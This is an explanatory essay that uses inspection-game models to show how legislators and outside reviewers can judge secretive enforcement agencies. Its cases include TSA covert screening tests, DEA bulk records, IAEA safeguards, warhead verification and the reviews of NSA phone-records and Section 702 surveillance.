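An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one player decides when to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. Researchers developed these models in the 1960s to analyze arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party may manipulate the data.

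Suppose a firm gains 1 if it breaks a ban undetected, loses 4 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it obeys. Inspectors visit with probability p and, for now, find every violation at the sites they visit. A firm that breaks the ban can expect

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

This is below zero whenever p is above 0.2. An agency that oversees 100 sites could therefore announce that it will visit 25 of them every month, and every firm would do better by obeying. The agency only needs to hide which 25 it has drawn. If that list leaked, firms at the other 75 sites could break the ban safely.

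Announcing the probability of inspection can even help the agency. Suppose an inspection costs 1, an undetected violation does 10 of damage, and a violation that inspectors catch does 5. If the agency cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, the only stable outcome is that it inspects 20% of the time and the firm breaks the ban 20% of the time, for an average cost of 2. If the agency announces that it will inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, and firms believe it, they always obey and the average cost falls to about 0.2, all of it from inspections. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership.

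The firms have to believe the announcement, though. Once everyone obeys, inspectors find nothing, and the agency could save money by quietly skipping visits. Firms that suspect this will start to cheat again. An outsider who publicly confirms that the agency carries out its promised inspections therefore helps it deter violators.

A fixed quota of inspections can also show a site when it will not be inspected. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys as long as inspections remain, but has no reason to afterward. A factory that gets exactly one visit a year and has had it in March knows that it is safe until January. The agency can avoid this by choosing at random from all the sites every month, and it does not need to keep the overall frequency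 secret.

Real tools also miss violations. If they find only half the violations at the sites inspectors visit, the firm can expect 1 − 2.5p, so p has to exceed 0.4. The detection rate is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the tools find the violation. In this example it must exceed 20%, however the agency achieves it.

Tools can also accuse innocent people. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Rothenstein and Zamir added both kinds of error to an earlier inspection model. In the example, suppose the tools, which find half of violations, also wrongly accuse 10% of the honest firms they check, and that these firms lose 4 too. Firms that obey now risk a loss, so p has to exceed 1 ÷ (2.5 − 0.4), or about 0.48. A reviewer would want to know the rate of false accusations anyway, because such accusations are one of the burdens that the ban puts on honest people.

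The best argument for secrecy about tools is that it hides their blind spots. If firms learn that the scanners cannot see into lead-lined boxes, anyone who uses such a box expects to gain 1 whatever p is, so no number of inspections deters them. But this argument applies only until the agency fixes the blind spot, and an agency that can keep it secret is under less pressure to fix it.

Whether to keep the tools' overall performance secret is harder to decide. If the tools find only 15% of violations, even visiting every site leaves the detection rate below 20%. The agency might still deter violators who believe that the tools find half. Publishing the true figure would correct that belief, so the agency has a good reason to keep it secret. But legislators have an equally good reason to want it, since they are paying for protection that one leak could destroy. If violators underestimate the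 tools, publication would strengthen deterrence. Some violators may therefore take an agency's refusal to publish as a sign that its tools are poor.

These thresholds depend on what violators want. To deter a government that values a nuclear weapon at 10 and expects to lose only 4 if caught, inspectors would need a detection rate above 71%. Penalties hardly matter to a bomber who expects to die on the plane, so airport screeners have to find the bomb. Publishing a low detection rate is more dangerous in such cases than in the example with firms.

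### Why reviewers need the detection rate

Agencies like to report how many violations they found, but the number means little by itself. Suppose ten violations occur in a year, and inspectors have the same independent chance, d, of finding each one. The chance that they find none is (1 − d)¹⁰.

| Detection rate | Chance of finding none of ten violations | Likely total if inspectors find three |
|---|---|---|
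| 5% | about 60% | 60 |
| 20% | about 11% | 15 |
| 50% | about 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | one in ten billion | 3 or 4 |

An agency that detects 5% of violations would report none in most years, even if ten firms broke the ban every year. Even with 58 violations, it would have about a 5% chance of reporting none. If it detected 90% of violations, a report of none would be very good evidence that the ban was working or that nobody wanted to break it.

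The calculation assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely, which is wrong if violators share information. Suppose the tools always detect half of the possible tricks and never detect the other half. If ten violators each choose a trick at random, the chance that all ten get through is about one in a thousand. If they all copy the same trick, the chance is one in two. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the tools consistently miss a large share of tricks, which the average detection rate would not show.

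Agencies cannot work out their detection rate from their own arrests, because they don't know how many violators they missed. They need to plant some violations themselves, as the airport testers did, or compare their results with an independent count. If an agency has done neither, a reviewer should conclude that it does not know how well it works.

Most reviewers need only a rough range for the rate. Knowing that it is below 10%, or that it is above 80%, would usually be enough to decide whether a clean record means anything. A violator would learn much less from such a range than from a list of the items that got past the inspectors.

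### Successful deterrence and absent danger

Even if inspectors would catch 100% of violators, a reviewer can't tell from the inspection records why they have caught nobody. Either the inspections have scared people off, which is an excellent reason to renew the agency, or nobody wants to break the ban, which is a good reason to close it.

A reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence of deterrence. If an agency scares people off late in their preparations, they may leave traces such as orders for special equipment, questions to suppliers or half-built workshops. Former violators can explain why they stopped. High black-market prices suggest that people still want the banned product. Countries with weaker enforcement may show what would happen without the agency, if their circumstances are similar enough.

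The most direct way to test whether firms are still tempted to break the ban is to change the amount of enforcement. In the earlier example, the agency could announce a 15% chance of inspection at half of the sites, chosen at random, and keep it at 25% at the others. If the firms are still tempted, violations should increase at the first group, where the detection rate is now too low to deter them. If violations don't increase, the temptation has probably gone. The agency would need a separate way of counting violations, because fewer inspections would also find fewer of them. This experiment would be too dangerous for a ban whose first violation could kill a million people.

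On July 8, 2025, DHS began letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The old rule followed a passenger's attempt in 2001 to set off explosives in his shoes, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). A year without a shoe bomb would not show that the rule was unnecessary. If terrorists attempted one such attack per decade on average, about 90% of years would pass without an attempt even without the rule. For rare dangers, reviewers have to rely more on evidence of plans and preparations, which agencies are often reluctant to release.

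### Tests of airport screening

Covert tests are the closest any enforcing agency comes to measuring its detection rate. DHS's inspector general sends people through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from one round, in which testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 95%. The department then reassigned the TSA's acting head.

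Seventy tests are enough to show that the detection rate was bad, if they were typical of screening in general. Three successes in 70 would put the rate somewhere between about 1% and 12%.

John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that the results were the same at every airport and that he had found "layers of security simply missing" (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015). The failures involved equipment, procedures and people. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that, according to Roth, the results did not surprise the TSA because its own tests had shown much the same thing. The agency had therefore known about its poor detection rate before the public did.

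Roth nevertheless told senators that the TSA was right to classify the test results as Secret, along with any analysis of trends and the specific weaknesses. His argument is convincing for the weaknesses but less so for trends, which are almost all a reviewer needs to judge whether the agency is improving. No public evidence shows that anyone used the leaked figure to plan an attack, but attacks are so rare that this doesn't prove publishing it was harmless.

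The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) announced that testers had again found weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures. It made eight recommendations but withheld the details. International Airport Review reported that Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the classified briefing "disturbing". The leaked failure rate this time was about 80%. If both leaks are accurate, the detection rate rose from about 4% to 20%, though the two rounds may not have used the same tricks. Without the leaks, the public would have known only that there were "vulnerabilities" in both years.

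Later summaries were no more informative. For one round of tests on checked baggage, the inspector general did not even publish the three recommendations, according to Homeland Security Today. GAO (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the TSA's own testing program but omitted the test results from the public version.

Much of the withheld material is not classified. The TSA can mark details of transport security as Sensitive Security Information, which restricts who may see them. POGO, a group that campaigns against government secrecy and waste, reported in *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)* that another report from the inspector general had concluded that the TSA was "abusing its stewardship" of this label. Roth saw no conflict between this complaint and his support for classifying the test results. In testimony from the DHS Office of Inspector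 General, he said that effective oversight depended on "detailed, balanced and public reports".

The shoe policy led to a more extreme dispute. In covert tests in 2025, the inspector general, by then Joseph Cuffari, found that the TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively. He sent the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, an urgent warning on August 26, according to Capitol Releases (2026). The department raised the classification of a key finding to Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, including three members of Congress. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that none of the TSA's leaders was on the list. Cuffari therefore could not discuss the problem with the agency responsible for fixing it.

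Noem testified that DHS had carried out all of Cuffari's recommendations, but he wrote in March that he had received no evidence of this. DHS and TSA spokespeople called his account misleading and said they had taken every recommended step, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. An ordinary legislator had no way to tell who was right. Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded on April 3 that the TSA withdraw the policy, and CBS News reported that the recommendations were still unresolved.

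An agency should hide a specific weakness like the scanners' blind spot from terrorists. But press reports had described the blind spot by the spring of 2026, so the restrictions no longer did much to hide it. They had also delayed official discussion of a repair by months.

Reviewers also need to check the figures an agency gives them. In a separate audit, the TSA refused to give Cuffari's staff direct access to its database for checking passengers against watch lists. It supplied extracts instead, which his office could not validate, as he explained in a letter that Peters (2026) forwarded to the department's general counsel.

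### The drug agency's bulk data

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the US ban on drugs such as heroin. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) describes two programs in which the DEA collected records in bulk without first linking them to a suspect. From the 1990s until 2013, the DEA ordered phone companies to hand over records of all their calls from the United States to countries it associated with drugs. These records of billions of calls included the numbers, dates and lengths, but not what people said. From 2008 to 2013, the DEA also collected the names of everyone who bought a certain product from selected sellers, then searched for those names in police databases. Censors blacked out the product's name almost everywhere in the review, but one passage they missed mentions money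 counters.

The DEA sensibly kept the second program secret because it feared that traffickers who knew about it would get their machines some other way, which would have been easy. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from asking how well the program worked.

In its spreadsheet, the DEA credited the program with 131 arrests and $48 million in seized cash between fiscal 2008 and 2014. The inspector general did not test these totals and gave several reasons to doubt them. For most of those years, the totals included results from another operation that the DEA could not separate out. They also made no allowance for suspects whom agents would have pursued anyway. But the spreadsheet may have left out some successes, because field offices had no standard way of reporting results. Even if all 131 arrests were due to the program, fewer than one in a hundred of the tens of thousands of purchase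 records the DEA had collected led to an arrest.

Some DEA staff already doubted the program. The agency's lawyer in Chicago, where the idea began, said his agents regarded the headquarters version as "a resounding failure", partly because the names arrived so late. In 2013 headquarters started checking names against its databases before sending them out. Over the next seven months it counted ten arrests, compared with six in the whole previous fiscal year. The numbers are small, but they suggest that asking about performance in 2009 might have improved the program much sooner.

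Few outsiders could ask about the phone program either. Four members of Congress received briefings in 1996 and 1997, and then no member did until 2007. That year the DEA told a congressional committee that it kept detailed records of searches so that auditors could check them, but it audited none of the searches before the collection ended. The DEA also did not intend to take unwilling phone companies to court, so a judge was unlikely to rule on whether its demands were legal.

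The Justice Department suspended the phone collection in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks about a similar program at the National Security Agency. From 2014 the DEA used a milder method, in which phone companies keep the records and the agency asks about particular numbers. A sunset review would have covered "less restrictive" alternatives like this one. The FBI had argued for restoring the old collection, saying that identifying the leaders of trafficking groups would have been "substantially more" difficult without it. That may be true, but the FBI cited only selected cases and did not compare the two methods.

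The inspector general began the review in 2013 and published it in 2019, partly because the DEA held back documents or delivered them late and heavily blacked out. Cooperation improved markedly in 2015, but the DEA and another government body still had the final say on what to remove from the public version. The inspector general thought some of the removed material was not sensitive.

In March 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General released much of the missing text about a third program, Hemisphere, in which a phone company searches its own records for law enforcement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had appealed for the full text, highlighted one DEA analyst's claim that Hemisphere was about 80% accurate at identifying relevant phone numbers. The inspector general could not substantiate the claim. The public had to wait six years to learn this, although the information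 would not have helped a drug trafficker.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, publishes more of its conclusions than either American agency. Every year it publishes what it has concluded about the countries it inspects. But its standard agreements require it to protect the commercial and industrial secrets that inspectors learn, and mostly forbid it to pass on details of a country's facilities. Without these protections, governments would be much less willing to admit inspectors.

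The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered 190 countries. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach this "broader conclusion", it needs extra information and access under an agreement called an additional protocol. For another 61 countries with that protocol, it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

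The IAEA reached no conclusion for 15 countries that still use an outdated agreement for states with very little nuclear material, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. A year earlier, it had drawn conclusions for all such countries. The IAEA (2025) explained that it could check too little there and that these countries had had time to update their agreements since 2005. An agency that only wanted to look successful would probably not have made this change.

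A reviewer can learn from these categories how far the inspectors could look, but not what they saw. The IAEA also publishes figures on its effort, reporting more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Researchers have used inspection games to work out how it should divide this effort. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for an objective rule for sharing inspections among countries, with deterrence as the main goal. Such a rule could be public, as long as the dates of surprise visits stayed secret.

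When the IAEA has serious doubts about a country, it can say much more. Its governing board asked for a full assessment, by spring 2025 at the latest, of possible undeclared material in Iran. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is public. The head of the agency told the board that Iran had stockpiled over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. He said he could not assure the board that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions, according to the IAEA.

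However, the annual conclusions do not include a detection rate for hidden programs, which is a serious gap. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq was running a secret weapons program that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency created the additional protocol partly in response. The distinction between the 75 countries and the 61 is therefore useful, but a reviewer cannot use it to estimate how likely the agency would be to find a well-hidden enrichment plant in any of them.

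### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Sometimes the object of an inspection is secret. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each will want proof that the other is not handing over fakes, but neither will let foreign inspectors study how its real warheads are designed. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

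Their method compares each warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. It works like this:

1. The host country secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce.
2. The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the warhead, which adds the positive image to the detectors.
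3. If the warhead matches the reference, the positive and negative cancel out, and every detector shows the same total apart from random noise.
4. If someone has removed or replaced material, the totals differ.

The host could try to cheat by loading a negative that matches a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare several sets of detectors in advance, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference and which on the warhead they are testing. With two sets, a host that prepared one for the real warhead and one for the fake would have a 50% chance of exposure in each round. Its chance of getting through ten rounds undetected would be about one in a thousand.

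The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version and used it to tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes without recording them. Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested another approach in 2018, using radiation that responds to particular isotopes. They could distinguish a mock warhead containing uranium from a hoax containing lead. Neither team used a real warhead, and a treaty would still have to settle practical questions, such as how inspectors can trust the equipment.

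This is an advance for inspections because it removes one common excuse for refusing them and gives inspectors a result they could publish. But it can only test an object that someone has already put in front of them. It cannot find a warhead in an undeclared tunnel, so it gives no detection rate for hidden weapons. It also cannot show whether a country would build more warheads if the inspections stopped, which a legislature would need to know before closing the agency.

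## Outside reviewers with access to secrets

The neutron detectors let inspectors check whether a warhead is real without learning its design. No machine can check a threat assessment this way, so governments give clearances to a few outsiders, who read the files and tell everyone else what they concluded.

In the disclosure model, giving an outside reviewer access to the secret evidence would solve most of the problem. Suppose a legislature wants to close every agency whose evidence is worth less than 0.3. A reviewer who had read the silent agencies' files would only need to publish whether each agency was above or below 0.3. The legislature would then close the weak agencies and keep the one at 0.9 open, and the evidence would stay secret.

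This works only if people have good reason to trust the outsider. Four tests help to decide whether they do:

1. **Full access.** The reviewer can see any file it asks for, including the agency's own doubts about its work.
2. **Independence.** Nobody who gains from the agency's survival can choose, dismiss or punish the reviewer.
3. **A mandate to ask about need.** The reviewer may ask whether a power is still necessary, as well as whether officials use it lawfully.
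4. **Freedom to publish a conclusion.** The reviewer can tell the public what it concluded without the agency's permission, even if the evidence stays secret.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had excellent access but supported the program it oversaw. The inspector general who reviewed the drug agency's bulk data was much more critical, but the agency helped decide what the public could read.

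A reviewer's independence affects how much legislators can learn from a recommendation to renew an agency. Suppose 30% of agencies ought to close, an honest reviewer always gives the right answer, and a captured one, who has come to serve the agency, always recommends renewal. If legislators think the reviewer is equally likely to be honest or captured, a recommendation to renew lowers the chance that the agency ought to close from 30% to about 18%. If they know the reviewer is honest, it lowers the chance to zero. A recommendation to close is convincing in either case, because a captured reviewer never makes one.

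### The phone-records program and the 54 plots

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court hears the government's requests in secret. In May 2006 it accepted a very broad reading of "relevant" and let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect phone companies' records in bulk, because a terrorist's calls might be anywhere in them. Like the drug agency's phone records, these did not include what people said. The court did not write an opinion explaining this reading until August 2013.

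An analyst started a search from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, then looked at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 contacts, the third step alone could reach more than 400,000 numbers. In 2012 analysts started searches from fewer than 300 numbers.

Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when the public knew nothing of the program. Before each vote, the executive branch sent the intelligence committees a classified paper for other members of Congress to read. In 2011 the House committee did not share it, though members could attend briefings. That year Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act (Eddington, 2026, *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*). In March 2013 Wyden tried to get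 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, to acknowledge the collection at a public hearing, according to The Intercept (2026). Clapper denied that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

Snowden's leak exposed the program that June. Officials defended it by saying that the NSA's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots and related activities. But this total also included cases involving Section 702, under which the NSA collects the content of foreigners' messages. The phone records had played a part in only 12 of the 54.

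The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, examined each of those 12 cases. Its five members had security clearances and received classified briefings and documents. They asked what the phone records had added to what investigators already knew or could have learned in other ways. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, for instance, the records revealed a phone number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about him.

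In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. The program had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and recommended ending it.

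Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand argued that a program's value also depends on what it might do in a future emergency. Cook thought the majority gave too little credit to other benefits, such as showing quickly that a foreign plot had no American participants.

Brand had a reasonable point about rare events. A program that was decisive once every 20 years on average would have about a 70% chance of going seven years without a decisive case. But the board had examined real investigations, not just counted quiet years, and found that the records mostly duplicated other methods. If the program had been decisive in even a fifth of such cases, the chance of finding none among 12 would have been about 7%. Officials had also picked these cases to defend the program, so the cases were probably among its best.

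Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular numbers. The replacement did little better. The NSA deleted three years of records in 2018 because of technical errors and later suspended the program. In 2020 the board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads produced nothing, and the other led to an investigation. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

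The board's report was one of several reasons for the 2015 reform. A review group President Obama appointed reached a similar conclusion in December 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the collection was illegal.

### What made the check possible

The board could review the program publicly because Snowden had already leaked it. Senators asked for the review in the weeks after the leak, and the government then declassified enough for the board to publish its reasoning. Without the leak, the board might have reached the same conclusion but had to put it in a classified annex.

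The timing of the leak also helped, because the board had members by then. Congress created the board on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation and made it independent in 2007, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. The Senate confirmed its first full-time chairman in May 2013, about a month before the leak. It also helped that officials had made a claim precise enough to test. If they had said only that the program was vital, the board would have had no list of cases to work through.

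The three members who voted to end the program were Democrats nominated by Obama, whose administration was defending it in court. The board's answer was one that a captured reviewer never gives in the earlier calculation.

Others had seen the secrets for years without publicly reaching this conclusion, but cleared legislators can sometimes end a program quietly. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall later revealed that they had spent much of 2011 asking officials for evidence that a similar program for email records worked. The senators said that officials could not produce any. The NSA stopped the program that year.

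### Britain's review of bulk powers

A cleared reviewer in Britain reached nearly the opposite conclusion about similar powers. In 2016 the government wanted Parliament to put several kinds of bulk surveillance on a firmer legal footing. The Labour opposition demanded an independent check of the evidence that the powers were useful. The government gave the job to David Anderson, a barrister who was already its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation.

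Anderson and three colleagues examined about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies, along with internal documents. For each power, they asked whether it had helped and whether officials could have got the same result some other way. In his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, published that August, Anderson found a proven case for three powers:

- intercepting communications in bulk
- acquiring communications records in bulk, the closest match to the American phone program
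- holding large sets of personal data, such as travel records

He found a distinct but unproven case for a fourth power, hacking devices in bulk. The alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive, or did not exist. Parliament passed the law in November.

Anderson and the US board may have reached different findings partly because they considered different questions. The board looked for concrete effects on threats against the United States, while Anderson counted a wider range of benefits, including work against cyberattacks and organized crime. His terms of reference did not include deciding whether the powers were proportionate, meaning whether the benefits justified the intrusion on everyone else.

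The agencies supplied most of the cases in both reviews, which weakens a positive finding more than a negative one. If an agency's best examples fail, its ordinary work is unlikely to be better, but successful examples show only that the power has sometimes worked, not how often. Reading internal documents helps with this problem, because officials are less likely to have written them with a reviewer in mind.

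The campaign group Liberty called the review rushed and questioned its impartiality. Anderson had about three months, and his team included a former senior engineer from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Without such people he might not have known which documents to request. Anderson himself had a record of criticizing the government. A year earlier he had called the existing surveillance law "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable".

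### Australia's monitor

Australia is unusual in having a permanent reviewer whose duties explicitly include considering whether counterterrorism and security laws are still necessary. A 2010 act gives this duty to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who must also consider whether the laws remain proportionate to the threat. The monitor can compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. The prime minister receives each report and must put an unclassified version before Parliament within 15 sitting days.

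The first monitor, Bret Walker, used this mandate fully. He reviewed a 2003 law that let the domestic intelligence agency have people detained for up to a week for questioning, even if they were not suspects. The agency had never used the power. Walker recommended abolishing it in 2012, and a later monitor, Roger Gyles, agreed in 2016. Parliament repealed it in 2020.

An unused power is easy to review because nobody has to weigh secret successes against its harms. Even so, the repeal came eight years after Walker recommended it. In 2014 the government also tried to abolish the monitor's office as unnecessary red tape, then gave up the plan as concern grew about Australians fighting in Syria. A reviewer has little security if the government can propose closing the office after a critical report, though the attempt doesn't prove that ministers were punishing Walker.

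### Legislators who cannot share what they know

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of the NSA's warrantless surveillance at a secret briefing. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He put a copy of the letter in a safe. Although he had access to the secret, he could neither get the help he needed to review it nor tell most of his colleagues.

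Wyden has tried to get around this limit by writing classified letters for other members. In April 2026 he told colleagues that he would deposit one with House Security about a secret legal interpretation of Section 702. The letter described a matter that he thought the government could safely declassify. He had said in March that Congress was debating Section 702 "with insufficient information" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*). Members who read such a letter still can't explain to voters how it affected their decision.

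Originator control, the rule that secret information can be shared only with the consent of whoever supplied it, can block a reviewer who has every other legal power. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, wanted to read a European supervisory body's report on a US program that tracks terrorists' money. She had a legal right to inspect EU documents, but Europol, the EU's police agency, refused because the United States had not consented. O'Reilly asked whether an ally should have a veto over the EU's democratic oversight.

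### Courts that take the government's word

Judges are much harder to dismiss than board members, but they often decline to look at the evidence. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the plane had been testing secret equipment, and it refused to show the report even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows.

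The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. It held that the government could withhold evidence if disclosure posed a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. It also held that judges should not insist on reading the document, even in private, when the circumstances made that danger clear enough. None of the justices had read the report. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

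The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire, missing heat shields and poor emergency preparation, but nothing about how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. An appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect details of the plane and its mission. Whatever the motive, the Supreme Court had created a lasting rule about secrets in a case where reading the report would probably have shown that it was mostly an ordinary record of negligence.

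Other lawsuits fail before a judge reaches the evidence. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove, without access to secret evidence, that the NSA had collected their messages.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sees classified material, but it relies heavily on the agencies to describe their own conduct. The NSA checked incoming phone records every day against a list of numbers, and it had told the court that every number on the list met the legal standard for suspicion. In January 2009 the court learned that only 1,935 of 17,835 did, because Justice Department lawyers had noticed the error and reported it. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this safeguard had never worked effectively, although judges had been renewing the program for almost three years.

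Public claims can also differ from what judges see. Officials had presented Moalin's case as the clearest success of the phone-records program. In 2020 an appeals court upheld his conviction but found the program illegal. The judges, who had read the secret file, wrote that any impression of such a success was inconsistent with it.

### The US board since January 2025

The board itself has become much weaker. In January 2025 President Trump asked its three Democratic members to resign and then fired them, leaving only one member, the Republican Beth Williams. Eddington notes that the board needs three members to begin new investigations or issue reports.

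Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled the firings unlawful, finding that the statute implied protection from dismissal even though it does not mention it. The government appealed, and the appeals court waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about another agency. That ruling ended removal protections for independent agencies, according to *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). If so, the board members' chances look poor. Their case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for protecting them.

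Meanwhile the board has kept publishing, in a reduced form. On April 2, 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, it released its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (PCLOB, 2026). The cover labels it a staff report and lists Williams as the only member. The report said that 63% of the articles in Trump's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from the program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), said the report made a strong case for renewal. Civil liberties groups questioned whether its findings were valid, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

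The 63% figure measures how often officials used the information. It does not show how often the president would have lacked something important without it, the question the board had asked about the phone records in 2014. The report also left out the secret legal interpretation that Sen. Ron Wyden refers to, although the board had covered it in a classified annex in 2023, according to his office's *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*.

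The report may still be right about the program's value. In July 2014, all five members found Section 702 valuable after reviewing cases as they had for the phone-records program. In about 30 of those cases, Section 702 had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. That endorsement was more convincing than the 2026 one because three of the five had recommended ending the phone-records program six months earlier.

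### Section 702 and what a sunset clause can force out

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, so it has had to vote on it repeatedly. It renewed the section for five years in 2012 and six years in 2018. It extended the section by four months in late 2023, then renewed it for two years in April 2024.

Legislators knew little when they cast the first of these votes. Wyden wanted an estimate of how many Americans' messages the program collected along with foreigners'. The responsible inspector general had told him that making one would itself violate Americans' privacy. The Senate rejected Wyden's amendment on the subject by 52 to 43, six months before Snowden's leaks.

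Legislators had better information before the 2024 vote because the government had released a court opinion in 2023 documenting 278,000 improper FBI searches of the data. A proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages then failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Publishing the opinion probably helped the reformers get that close. But they were arguing about how the program was run, and almost nobody in Congress proposed ending it.

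In May 2025, FBI Director Kash Patel closed the bureau office whose audits had found those searches and moved its duties to another division, according to Eddington.

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved the program for another year in an opinion that remains secret. The court found that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without following the legal limits, according to press reports that the Brennan Center summarized. The Justice Department is appealing because the court restricted the tools, according to CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026).

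The department gave Congress a classified copy in April. Members also received a CIA fact sheet and a 24-page booklet that the intelligence agencies had issued for the public. These described the program's successes and the bodies that oversee it, including the board that had lost most of its members. Eddington, a Cato Institute critic of the program, found only one well-documented case in which it had helped stop an attack on American soil, the 2009 subway plot. The agencies pointed to other benefits that a count of attacks leaves out, such as warnings of cyberattacks and seizures of fentanyl. Some of their examples are classified, so outsiders cannot check them.

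Section 702 was due to expire on April 20. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that Trump wanted, so Congress extended it to April 30, Michigan Public (2026) reported. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). But House leaders had agreed to attach a ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate majority leader had already ruled that out.

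Congress needed another short extension, and Wyden could delay it. He agreed to let it go ahead only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Mark Warner, promised to request the opinion's release. In their letter, which Wyden read into the Congressional Record (2026), they expected publication within 15 days "to inform the Senate debate". Congress passed the extension, which moved the expiry date to June 12, but the administration did not release the opinion. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told senators that he had described its findings in another classified letter.

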